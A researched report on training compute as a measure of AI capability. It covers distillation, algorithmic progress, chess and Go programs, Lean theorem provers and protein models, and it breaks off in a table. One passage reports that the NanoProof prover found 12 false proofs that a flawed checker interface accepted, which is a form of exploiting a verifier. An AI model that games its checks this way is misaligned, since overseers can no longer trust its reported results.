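Part of o1's gain comes from inference compute, since a reasoning model writes many more tokens before it answers. The philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the two effects using OpenAI's published curves for o1 on AIME. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundred times more reinforcement-learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. The reinforcement-learning curve is about half as steep, so matching the 60-point gain through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times more compute (100 × 100).

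Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. It treats the factor of 10,000 with caution, because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes and newer training methods can have more than twice the slope.

Longer outputs require a lot of compute from a company with millions of users, but little from one person with a few hard questions. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so a 10,000-token answer takes 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^4 = 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about five billion times as much. The compute needed for inference therefore does little to prevent a single misuse, although long tasks with many steps can require far more.

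Tools make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. OpenAI's o3 did markedly better with tools than without them, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to external tools and databases.

### Distillation and other compute outside the count

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer first trains the teacher in the usual way and then runs it on a body of text. At each position the teacher assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the student learns to reproduce those probabilities. The student's loss at one position is:

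loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

The sum runs over all possible tokens w, where p(w) is the teacher's probability for a token and q(w) is the student's. In ordinary pre-training, p is 1 for the token the writer used and 0 for every other token. The teacher's probabilities contain more information, such as that three different words would have fitted almost equally well, so the student can learn more from each operation. "Distillation" also refers to a looser method, in which the teacher generates answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text. This method requires only access to the teacher's answers, which many companies sell.

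The usual count of a distilled model's training compute includes only the student's training. It leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and to run it to produce the training material. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capability of the language model BERT with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. If training BERT took 100 units, an official who looks only at the student's training would count 3, although producing DistilBERT from scratch would take at least 103.

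The difference is greater for reasoning models. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples that it had produced with R1, about 4 billion tokens in all. For the student with 14 billion parameters, this step took about 6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) = 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, on top of its original pre-training. Writing that many tokens takes R1 about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Training R1 took over 10,000 times as much as either. Epoch AI gives these scores for the teacher and its students:

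| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Adding the teacher's compute to each student's total would create the opposite error. The smallest student would then count as a model trained with more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, although its score on GPQA Diamond is not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

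The table also shows that smaller students lose more of some skills than others. Between the largest and the smallest student, the MATH score falls by 10 points and the GPQA Diamond score by 28. Epoch AI found a similar contrast in compute. Distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA Diamond score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates a several-fold reduction for broad capability but calls the evidence patchy. Part of that evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers had made other improvements besides distillation.

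The teacher may also belong to a competitor, in which case the developer cannot declare the teacher's training compute because it has no way of knowing the figure. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the Qwen students.

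Two other uses of compute are easy to leave out. Developers use existing models to generate synthetic training data. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which is unusually high. Developers also train reward models to score answers during reinforcement learning when a simple program cannot. OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for the company's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

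### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 may be the clearest case of a stronger model trained with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. The Epoch Capabilities Index is more useful for comparing them than any single test because it combines results from many tests, giving more weight to the more informative ones, and estimates each test's difficulty from the results. According to Epoch AI, the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but differences between models are meaningful. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, more than 12 points below GPT-5.

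Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute than GPT-5, though the totals for both models are uncertain. Its explanation is that new post-training methods for reasoning let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, $2 million of the new post-training on a $20 million base model matches $2 million of the old post-training on a $200 million one. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time than competition allowed.

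The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. If a larger model generated some of GPT-5's training data, a fuller count would narrow the gap or reverse it.

GPT-5 also fits a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most models that set records used less than three times its training compute. One of them, o3, scores 21 points higher than GPT-4 on the index. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but some of those runs, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not produce the best models.

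### How fast the compute for a fixed capability falls

A compute threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Published rates for this range from about 3 to 60 times a year, and a sceptical estimate for core methods alone is lower still. The rates measure different things:

| What the estimate measures | Fall in compute per year | Needed after two years for what once took 10^25 FLOP |
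|---|---|---|
| Core training methods alone, since the transformer | 1.3-fold | 6 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training for a fixed level of performance | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| All improvements at a leading developer | 4-fold | 6 × 10^23 |
| Cheapest model to reach a fixed test score, lower estimate | 16-fold | 4 × 10^22 |
| Cheapest model to reach a fixed test score, higher estimate | 60-fold | 3 × 10^21 |

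The 2.8-fold rate comes from earlier work by Epoch AI, which found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved every eight months. The fourfold rate is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) disputes both. It puts the gains from core methods at less than tenfold between 2018 and 2026, excluding the transformer itself and a correction to the balance of model size and data. The 1.3-fold rate comes from this estimate.

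It objects to the eight-month figure because efficiency gains can depend on scale. If transformers were 10 times as efficient as the older design in small models and 100 times as efficient in large ones, developers who switched once and then only built larger models would seem to make another tenfold gain without changing their methods. Amodei's guess includes gains from running models more efficiently on chips, which lowers the cost of training but not the number of operations.

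Estimates of how quickly compute requirements fall are highest when they track the model that reached each score with the least training compute. On an index of ten tests, that minimum fell about 16-fold a year between 2023 and 2025 at the median score level, and nearly 60-fold a year on a weighted average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven months after its Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with a tenth of the training compute.

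These rates include everything that helps a developer catch up, such as distillation, better data and reasoning training. They also include the effect of training aimed at the tests themselves, but they don't count the extra inference compute that reasoning models use. A single model whose training compute is underestimated can set the trend, which helps explain why the rates at individual score levels ranged from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year. The direction and rough size of the trend are more credible than the exact figure of 60.

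The faster rates are more useful for estimating how soon others can copy a capability, because they measure copying. The slower rates are closer to how much better methods help a developer that has no stronger model to learn from. The regression by Mertens and colleagues estimates shared progress, averaged across the field, at 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, or roughly threefold a year.

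The cost of using models is falling as well. On FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 per cent in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of achieving a fixed level of capability generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

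### Faster progress at the frontier

Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to ten record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and another to thirteen from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. The reasoning line also starts with a jump of nearly 5 points.

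Reasoning training may not account for the whole change. Epoch AI classed every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models is partly a comparison of newer and older ones. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, an earlier Epoch AI estimate that included older models, found that the pace of improvement rose from about 8 to 15 points a year, but it dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that developers increased inference compute and reinforcement learning at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

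That report found faster progress on three of four measures, all weighted towards mathematics and programming. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, so the faster trend may not extend to skills that are hard to score.

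### Where new capabilities appear first

Compute can still show where to look for new capabilities, even if it is a poor way to rank individual models. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind expect frontier capabilities to keep arising where developers spend the most. In November 2026 the top two models on the index were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing threefold a year.

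This argument works better for a developer's whole budget than for the training compute of one model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up about 10 per cent of this spending at OpenAI, 12 per cent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. Much of the rest goes on experiments to find out what works. A follower can learn some of what works from publications, staff who change jobs or the finished model, and so reach a similar result without repeating all the failed experiments.

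Even so, Epoch AI doubts that trailing developers can fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Better algorithms also help developers with more compute, and distillation narrows the gap several-fold but doesn't close it. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 on the index, close to the 142.7 of o1, which had come out a month earlier. R1 used an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP and o1 perhaps 4 × 10^25, though Epoch AI calls the o1 figure speculative.

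The best Chinese models have since stayed several months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, reached a level that OpenAI had passed almost seven months before. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was about five months behind in May 2026. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 that July, a level that GPT-5.4 Pro had passed in March, just over four months earlier, though the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score allows for a delay of three to seven months. The true gap may be wider, because developers of open models seem to train more heavily for the tests. A rule that applies only to the largest developers would therefore probably cover a new general capability when it first appears, but other developers may have it within half a year.

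A developer can get closer to the leading models by focusing on one skill. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which was about 7 points behind the leader on the general index when it was released. After further pre-training on code and reinforcement learning, Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of programming agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Moonshot had done most of the general training, so Cursor could use its own compute to improve programming.

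## Chess and mathematics programs with exact feedback

Cursor's Composer 2.5 came close to the leading programming agents by concentrating on one skill, but it began as a general-purpose model. Some chess programs are trained only on chess. Chess, Go and formal mathematics suit such narrow training because a simple program can check exactly whether a game was won or a proof is valid. Small specialised systems still beat frontier models at chess, but general-purpose models caught up in mathematics within about two years, even though the checking is just as exact.

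### How much compute game programs use

IBM's Deep Blue, the first program to beat a world chess champion, used negligible training compute, so a rule based on training compute would not have covered it. It beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible continuations and judging positions with a formula that its programmers had written by hand. Epoch AI's table of training compute lists Deep Blue without a figure.

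Later programs learned to judge positions for themselves. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from games against itself, without human examples, and its successor AlphaZero did the same for chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. KataGo is an open-source Go program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street. Epoch AI gives these figures for the game programs and for three language models:

| System | Year | Domain | Training compute (FLOP) |
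|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 2019 | Go | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Chess, shogi and Go | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Go | 6.5 × 10^20 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | General | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | General | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | General | 5.0 × 10^26 |

By these figures, Grok 4 used about 770,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. An older estimate makes the gap far smaller. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero would then have used 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 230 times Epoch AI's figure. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar comparison, in which GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

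The two estimates probably disagree because only one includes the compute used to produce the games. A program of this kind may run its network about 800 times to choose each move while playing against itself. Learning from the resulting position takes one forward and one backward pass, which together use about as many operations as three runs. Producing the games would then take roughly 270 times as many operations as learning from each position once, which is close to the gap between the two estimates.

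The European Commission's rule for counting training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, so the higher figure for AlphaGo Zero would be the relevant one if the rule applied to such a program. By that figure, GPT-4 used only 140 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and Grok 4 about 3,300 times as much. AlphaGo Zero's training compute was very large by the standards of 2017.

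Training a strong Go program soon took less compute. The robotics researcher Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that KataGo cut the compute needed by a factor of 40, though he wasn't certain whether it was stronger than AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's two figures imply a factor of 28. Algorithmic progress therefore reduces the compute needed for narrow skills too.

### The chess strength of frontier models

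Chess players measure strength in Elo points. The difference between two ratings, d, gives the share of points that the stronger player should score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player 200 points ahead should score 76 per cent. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had several language models each play 32 games against engines of eight different strengths. They converted the results to the rating scale of Lichess, a large online chess site, and compared them with typical human ratings:

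| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN, 4 billion parameters | 2697 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |
| C1-4B, 4 billion parameters | 514 |

QUEEN, the team's own model, should score about 95 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the team estimates that the frontier models have around a thousand times as many parameters. With only 32 games per model, a rating could easily be wrong by 100 points, but the gap between these two is nearly 500. The comparison doesn't include OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

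Most of QUEEN's chess ability comes from Leela, a chess network with 240 million parameters that Bhaskar and colleagues connected to a general language model with 3 billion. Leela plays at a nearly superhuman level even without search, but it cannot explain its moves. When the team replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces on the board and repeated the early training, the rating fell from 1782 to 514. The other small model, C1-4B, also had chess-specific training but lost all 32 games, so a narrow focus makes high skill possible at a small size but doesn't guarantee it.

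QUEEN then improved from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of training on its own analysis. In each round it explained the positions that would follow its three most promising moves, another language model merged those explanations into one, and the team discarded results that the chess engine Stockfish showed to be worse. QUEEN began with a little distillation, because GPT-5.6 Sol had written the first examples. A second version started instead from explanations built from Stockfish's hand-written rules, and by the fourth stage it had reached 2497, compared with QUEEN's 2346 at the same stage. The method can therefore produce a strong player without help from a frontier model.

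General-purpose models have not gained chess skill in step with their general ability. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites an estimated rating of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, against 2630 for a language model trained on chess data. Later, *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) rated the much more capable o3, at its low reasoning setting, at about 758. These ratings come from different scales and ways of presenting the game, which may explain part of the drop. Still, a general model's chess skill seems to depend heavily on its training and on how it is prompted. The 2026 ratings suggest that frontier models have since reached the level of good club players, still far below the specialised programs.

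Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute was used to train Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol. If each used at least as much as GPT-4, it used more than 100 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, even by the higher estimate for AlphaGo Zero. QUEEN's total training compute is also unknown, because it would have to include Leela, the language model and the analysis that supplied its training data. The chess results therefore allow a firm comparison of the systems' size and playing strength, but only a rough comparison of their compute.

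### Where the savings come from

AlphaZero-style programs generate their own training data by playing against themselves. For each position, the network proposes moves and estimates who will win. A search then explores what might follow each proposal and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. The network trains to predict both the moves the search chose and the eventual winner. A better network improves the next search, and because the program plays itself, its opponent improves at the same rate. Developers can get more data by running the program for longer, whereas language model developers have to find more good text. However, the estimates for AlphaGo Zero show that generating the games can take far more compute than training on them.

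Each game also produces its own label, which is always correct. No human has to judge the play, and there is no reward model that could overrate a position that merely looks good. Ordinary text gives a much less direct training signal. A model that learns to predict commentary on a chess game has to predict the writer's phrasing as well as the moves, so most of what it learns won't help it win. The writer may also have been wrong about the position.

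The task is also small. Leela takes a board as 64 tokens, one for each square, and outputs probabilities for the legal moves and for a win, draw or loss. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, evaluating a position takes 2 × (2.4 × 10^8 parameters) × 64 tokens = 3.1 × 10^10 FLOP. DeepSeek's R1 uses more than twice that to write one token. A network that doesn't have to represent subjects such as French grammar or tax law can be small, so each practice game takes less compute.

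Search during play also reduces the training a program needs. A network that has learned only roughly which moves are good can compensate by looking further ahead, as Deep Blue did with no learned judgement. This replaces some training compute with inference compute. The size of this trade-off is hard to measure in chess, but an experiment on a simpler game has measured it directly.

### Strength and compute in Hex

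In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, chose Hex because changing the board size changes the game's difficulty but not its rules. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training, had them play one another, and set the rating of perfect play at zero. The largest runs used about 10^17 FLOP, 200 million times less than GPT-4. One gaming graphics card could train a model to near-perfect play on the largest board in under three hours.

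For each board size, Jones traced the best rating reached with each amount of compute. The ratings start on a plateau at random play, rise along a straight line and stop at perfect play. On the rising part, his fit is:

Elo = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × n − 4400

Here C is training compute in FLOP and n is the width of the board. Ten times more compute adds about 500 points to a program's rating, enough to win roughly 95 per cent of games against the weaker version. With twice the compute, the program wins about two games in three.

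Training compute is a very good proxy for playing strength in Hex because little else changes between runs. Every model plays the same game and learns by the same method, whereas the 809 language models in the earlier regression came from many developers with different data and training. Jones's line also follows the best run at each level of compute, much as a capability boundary does, so it leaves out weaker runs.

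The same amount of compute can produce very different playing strength on another task, even when the rules are identical. By the formula, 10^15 FLOP is enough for perfect play on a 7 × 7 board. On an 8 × 8 board, a program with that compute would be 190 points short of perfect play and win about 25 per cent of its games against a perfect player. On a 9 × 9 board, it would win about 3 per cent. Adding one row and one column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

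Jones could predict the curve for large boards from the curves for small ones, and the error shrank quickly as he added more sizes. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar growth of Elo with compute in Connect Four and Pentago. A forecaster who has studied one family of games can thus extrapolate within it, but cannot use these curves to estimate how much compute a prover or a chatbot needs.

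Jones also measured how far search can replace training. A model trained with a tenth of the compute could match a better-trained one by using about 15 times more search on each move. He varied the search from 1 position to 512, which at this ratio is equivalent to about 200 times more training compute. For a given network, the gains from more search eventually level off. As with reasoning models, the trade is better suited to winning a single game than to serving millions of users.

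### Provers that learn from a proof checker

Mathematics written in a formal language such as Lean can provide feedback as exact as a win at chess. A person or program first states a theorem in Lean. The proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which solves a goal or breaks it into simpler ones. Lean's kernel, a small, trusted part of the system, accepts the proof only if every step follows.

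*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter prover that uses this signal in much the way AlphaZero uses wins. The network reads the open goals and proposes six tactics. Lean runs them, and the program discards any that fail. If a tactic splits a goal in two, for example into the base case and the general step of a proof by induction, the search can work on each part separately but must prove both. Finished proofs become new training data. The program practises most on theorems at the edge of its ability, and it gets a higher reward for shallower proof trees.

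Theorem proving differs from chess in two ways. A chess program creates new positions by playing, but a prover needs someone to supply theorems. NanoProof practised on about 97,000 statements that other researchers had translated into Lean. The second difference is that its moves are pieces of text, written with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and they can refer to any of the hundreds of thousands of definitions and proofs in Lean's main library.

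Feedback on proofs is exact only if the program that supplies it has no gaps in its checking. An early version of the interface between the prover and Lean skipped part of the kernel's check, and NanoProof found 12 false proofs that the interface accepted. The team fixed the interface and now verifies every finished proof independently.

NanoProof's final run, including its final test, took 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP. It solved 50.8 per cent of the test problems in MiniF2F, a set of school-olympiad and undergraduate problems. It beat two earlier systems of the same kind, using 90 times less compute than HyperTree Proof Search and 7 times less than ABEL.

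AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, shows how expensive the same approach can become. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a network of 3 billion parameters that trained first on 300 billion tokens and then on 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million ordinary problems. By the usual rule, the first stage took 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^11) = 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Kripner and Straka put the total, including work on the 244 MiniF2F test problems, at about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. They derived it from DeepMind's reported use of its TPU chips:

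| Stage | TPU-days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 10 | under 0.01% |
| Translating problems into Lean | 100,000 | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80,000 | 26% |
| Extra training on individual test problems | 122,000 | 40% |

The total is rough because it assumes the chips ran at peak speed throughout. Even so, it places a single-task system with 3 billion parameters in the same range as a frontier model of 2023. Neither the system's parameter count nor the compute used for its initial training indicates this.

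The last row of the table is hard to classify as training or use. For a difficult problem, AlphaProof creates many variants of it and trains on them. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says this may take several days. At 500 TPU-days per problem, it takes about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or a hundredth of R1's estimated training compute. Using this method, AlphaProof solved three problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry alone, together solved four of the six problems and reached silver-medal level.

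### A small prover against a much larger one

Since then, other developers have trained provers by fine-tuning general language models. Some, such as the Goedel and DeepSeek provers, write a whole proof before submitting it to Lean. Others, such as BFS-Prover, search step by step with Lean's feedback. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared two of their own provers with larger ones on MiniF2F. The table adds three systems, with results from Kripner and Straka or Google DeepMind researchers.

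| Prover | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | MiniF2F score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10^20 | 50.8% |
| BFS-Prover | 7 billion | at least 7.6 × 10^23 | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | undisclosed | 82.4% |
| Kimina-Prover | 72 billion | undisclosed | 84.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, small | 8 billion | undisclosed | 84.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, large | 32 billion | undisclosed | 88.1% |
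| AlphaProof | 3 billion | about 2.4 × 10^25 | over 99% |

The small Goedel prover beat DeepSeek's prover at every number of attempts tested, despite having about 80 times fewer parameters. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) attributes this to three methods. The developers generated practice problems of gradually increasing difficulty, let the prover revise failed proofs using Lean's error messages, and averaged several versions of the model to keep its proofs varied.

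The 80-fold difference in model size overstates the difference in compute. DeepSeek's large model, like R1, uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, less than five times as many as the small Goedel prover. Neither developer published its total training compute, and Kripner and Straka's figure of 10^25 FLOP for the DeepSeek prover is a guess based on its size and training method. The comparison does show that better practice material and use of the checker can outweigh a large difference in model size. This helps explain why mathematics scores vary so much at equal compute in the regression by Mertens and colleagues.

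With error correction, the larger Goedel prover improved only from 90.4 per cent in 32 attempts to 92.6 per cent in 1,024. Targeted training was more effective than extra attempts, and took AlphaProof over 99 per cent.

The table also shows why it is risky to say these provers need little compute. BFS-Prover's lower bound covers only the training of the general model it started from, not the fine-tuning. Kripner and Straka point out that this initial training took about three orders of magnitude more compute than all of NanoProof. A developer who can download such a model doesn't have to do this training, and a count that starts with the fine-tuning would leave out nearly all of the prover's total training compute.

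### General models begin to use the checker

In 2025 general-purpose training reached the same level as specialised systems on olympiad problems. OpenAI's gold-medal result came from general reinforcement learning rather than formal tools, according to *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Sequoia Capital's interview with the team. Two formal provers, Aristotle and Seed-Prover, also reached gold-medal level on the same competition.

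*Formal Conjectures* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, provides a harder test that separates them better. It collects thousands of statements in Lean, many from research mathematics. The team tested different systems on 100 of these statements. Half were research problems that had already been solved, and most of the rest were simpler statements that help to check definitions.

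| System | Access to Lean while working | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 38.6% |
| Leanstral 1.5 | Yes | 38.0% |
| AlphaProof | Yes | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 62.0% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Yes | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 68.0% |

Every general model fell behind AlphaProof without Lean, but the general models overtook it once they could run Lean, read its errors and try again. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 35 points this way with no extra training. The exact feedback that had made specialised provers so effective was available to any model that could use a tool.

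AlphaProof was handicapped in this test because it ran with its tree search but without the extra training on each problem that had brought it success at the olympiad. More search raised its score from 43.1 to 48.7 per cent, so more effort per problem would probably have helped further. The general models also had generous budgets of up to $100 per problem. A lead of nearly 20 points on 100 problems is too large to put down to chance, but it applies only to these particular set-ups. The two-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and AlphaProof Nexus means very little.

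An audit found that 14 of the 100 problem statements didn't quite express the intended mathematics, including four that nobody could prove as written. Lean can check that a proof matches its statement, but not that the statement matches the intended mathematics. The researchers judged that the errors had little effect on the ranking.

### Why the advantage lasted longer in chess

One explanation for the contrast is that the rules of chess are fixed, so a program can generate all the training data it needs by playing. New mathematics often depends on an idea from a different field or a definition that nobody has written down yet. For example, to state the problems in *Formal Conjectures*, contributors had to write 251 files of definitions and basic results that were missing from Lean's main library.

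If the explanation is right, broad knowledge should help most on research problems, and the results are consistent with this. An 8-billion-parameter prover could do very well on MiniF2F, where most problems need only school or undergraduate mathematics. On the research-based set, systems that combined a frontier model's broad knowledge with the Lean checker did best. Claude Opus 5 solved 39 per cent of the problems without the checker and 68 per cent with it. Leanstral, a small model built for work in Lean, solved 38 per cent with the checker.

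Size could explain much of this pattern. Leanstral uses 6 billion parameters for each token and AlphaProof has 3 billion, so both are smaller as well as narrower than the frontier models. They may also have used much less compute, though the estimate for AlphaProof suggests otherwise. Separating breadth from scale would require training a narrow prover and a general model with equal compute, then giving them equal time on the same problems. Kripner and Straka say it is an open question whether small search-based provers can compete with large language models at equal compute. Outsiders cannot settle it from published results while the developers of the leading models keep their compute totals secret.

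A closed domain lets a small specialised system become strong with little compute, but it doesn't keep general-purpose models weak, as the chess ratings show. These models improved at chess even though the game needs little outside knowledge, and nothing in its rules prevents them from catching up with specialised systems if their developers train them on enough chess.

Proof checking has also begun to produce results on previously unsolved problems. AlphaProof Nexus settled nine open questions posed by Paul Erdős. OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, which establishes two of the four alternatives in the official Millennium Prize problem. The proof uses the formal statement that *Formal Conjectures* had published in advance. Neither an olympiad score nor a system's total training compute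 could have shown whether it was able to do this.

AlphaProof Nexus combines a general-purpose model with a specialised one, as QUEEN does in chess by joining a language model to Leela. In Nexus, Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a proof, revises it using Lean's error messages and passes some of the smaller steps to AlphaProof. Gemini solves 22 per cent of the test problems alone and 66 per cent as part of Nexus, with no change in its own training compute. Some of that gain probably comes from the repeated checking, since GPT-5.6 Luna improved by a similar amount with Lean alone. An official who looked up only Gemini's training compute would miss both the Lean checker and the estimated 10^25 FLOP or more that went into AlphaProof.

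## Protein and genome models and the limits of size

Biology has no exact, automatic checks like those that chess programs and theorem provers learn from. Only laboratory experiments can show a protein's shape or whether it still works after a mutation, and each may take months. Even so, one training run of AlphaFold 2, the best-known AI system in biology, used less than a five-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Some later protein models used hundreds of times more compute than AlphaFold 2, but on one common test the largest models do worse than smaller ones of the same design.

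### The training compute of AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of about 20 kinds of amino acid. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can quickly read a protein's sequence from DNA, but finding its shape by experiment takes months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have recently solved but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångström in the position of the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångström). The next-best entry had a median error of 2.8 ångström. AlphaFold 2 was almost as accurate outside the contest, with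 a median error of 1.46 ångström on 3,144 newer structures that had no close match in its training data.

Jumper and colleagues give no FLOP total, but they do describe the hardware. They trained the network on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about a week and then fine-tuned it for about four more days. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* lists two cores per chip and a peak of 123 trillion operations per second. At peak speed, the run would have taken:

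64 chips × 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 9.5 × 10^5 seconds = 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP

According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, large training runs usually reach 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed, which gives 2.2 to 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP for one model. The team trained five, and an earlier model produced some of their training data, so a full count could be about six times higher. Even that higher total is roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

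Other biology models span a wide range of training compute. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) estimates that RoseTTAFold, an open-source structure predictor, cost about $10,000 to train at the prices of the time. The table's compute figure for RoseTTAFold comes from the same paper. The figures for the two smallest language models come from *ProtModernBERT* (2026), those for the next two from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, and the last from Biohub's *ESM3*.

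| Model | Type | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
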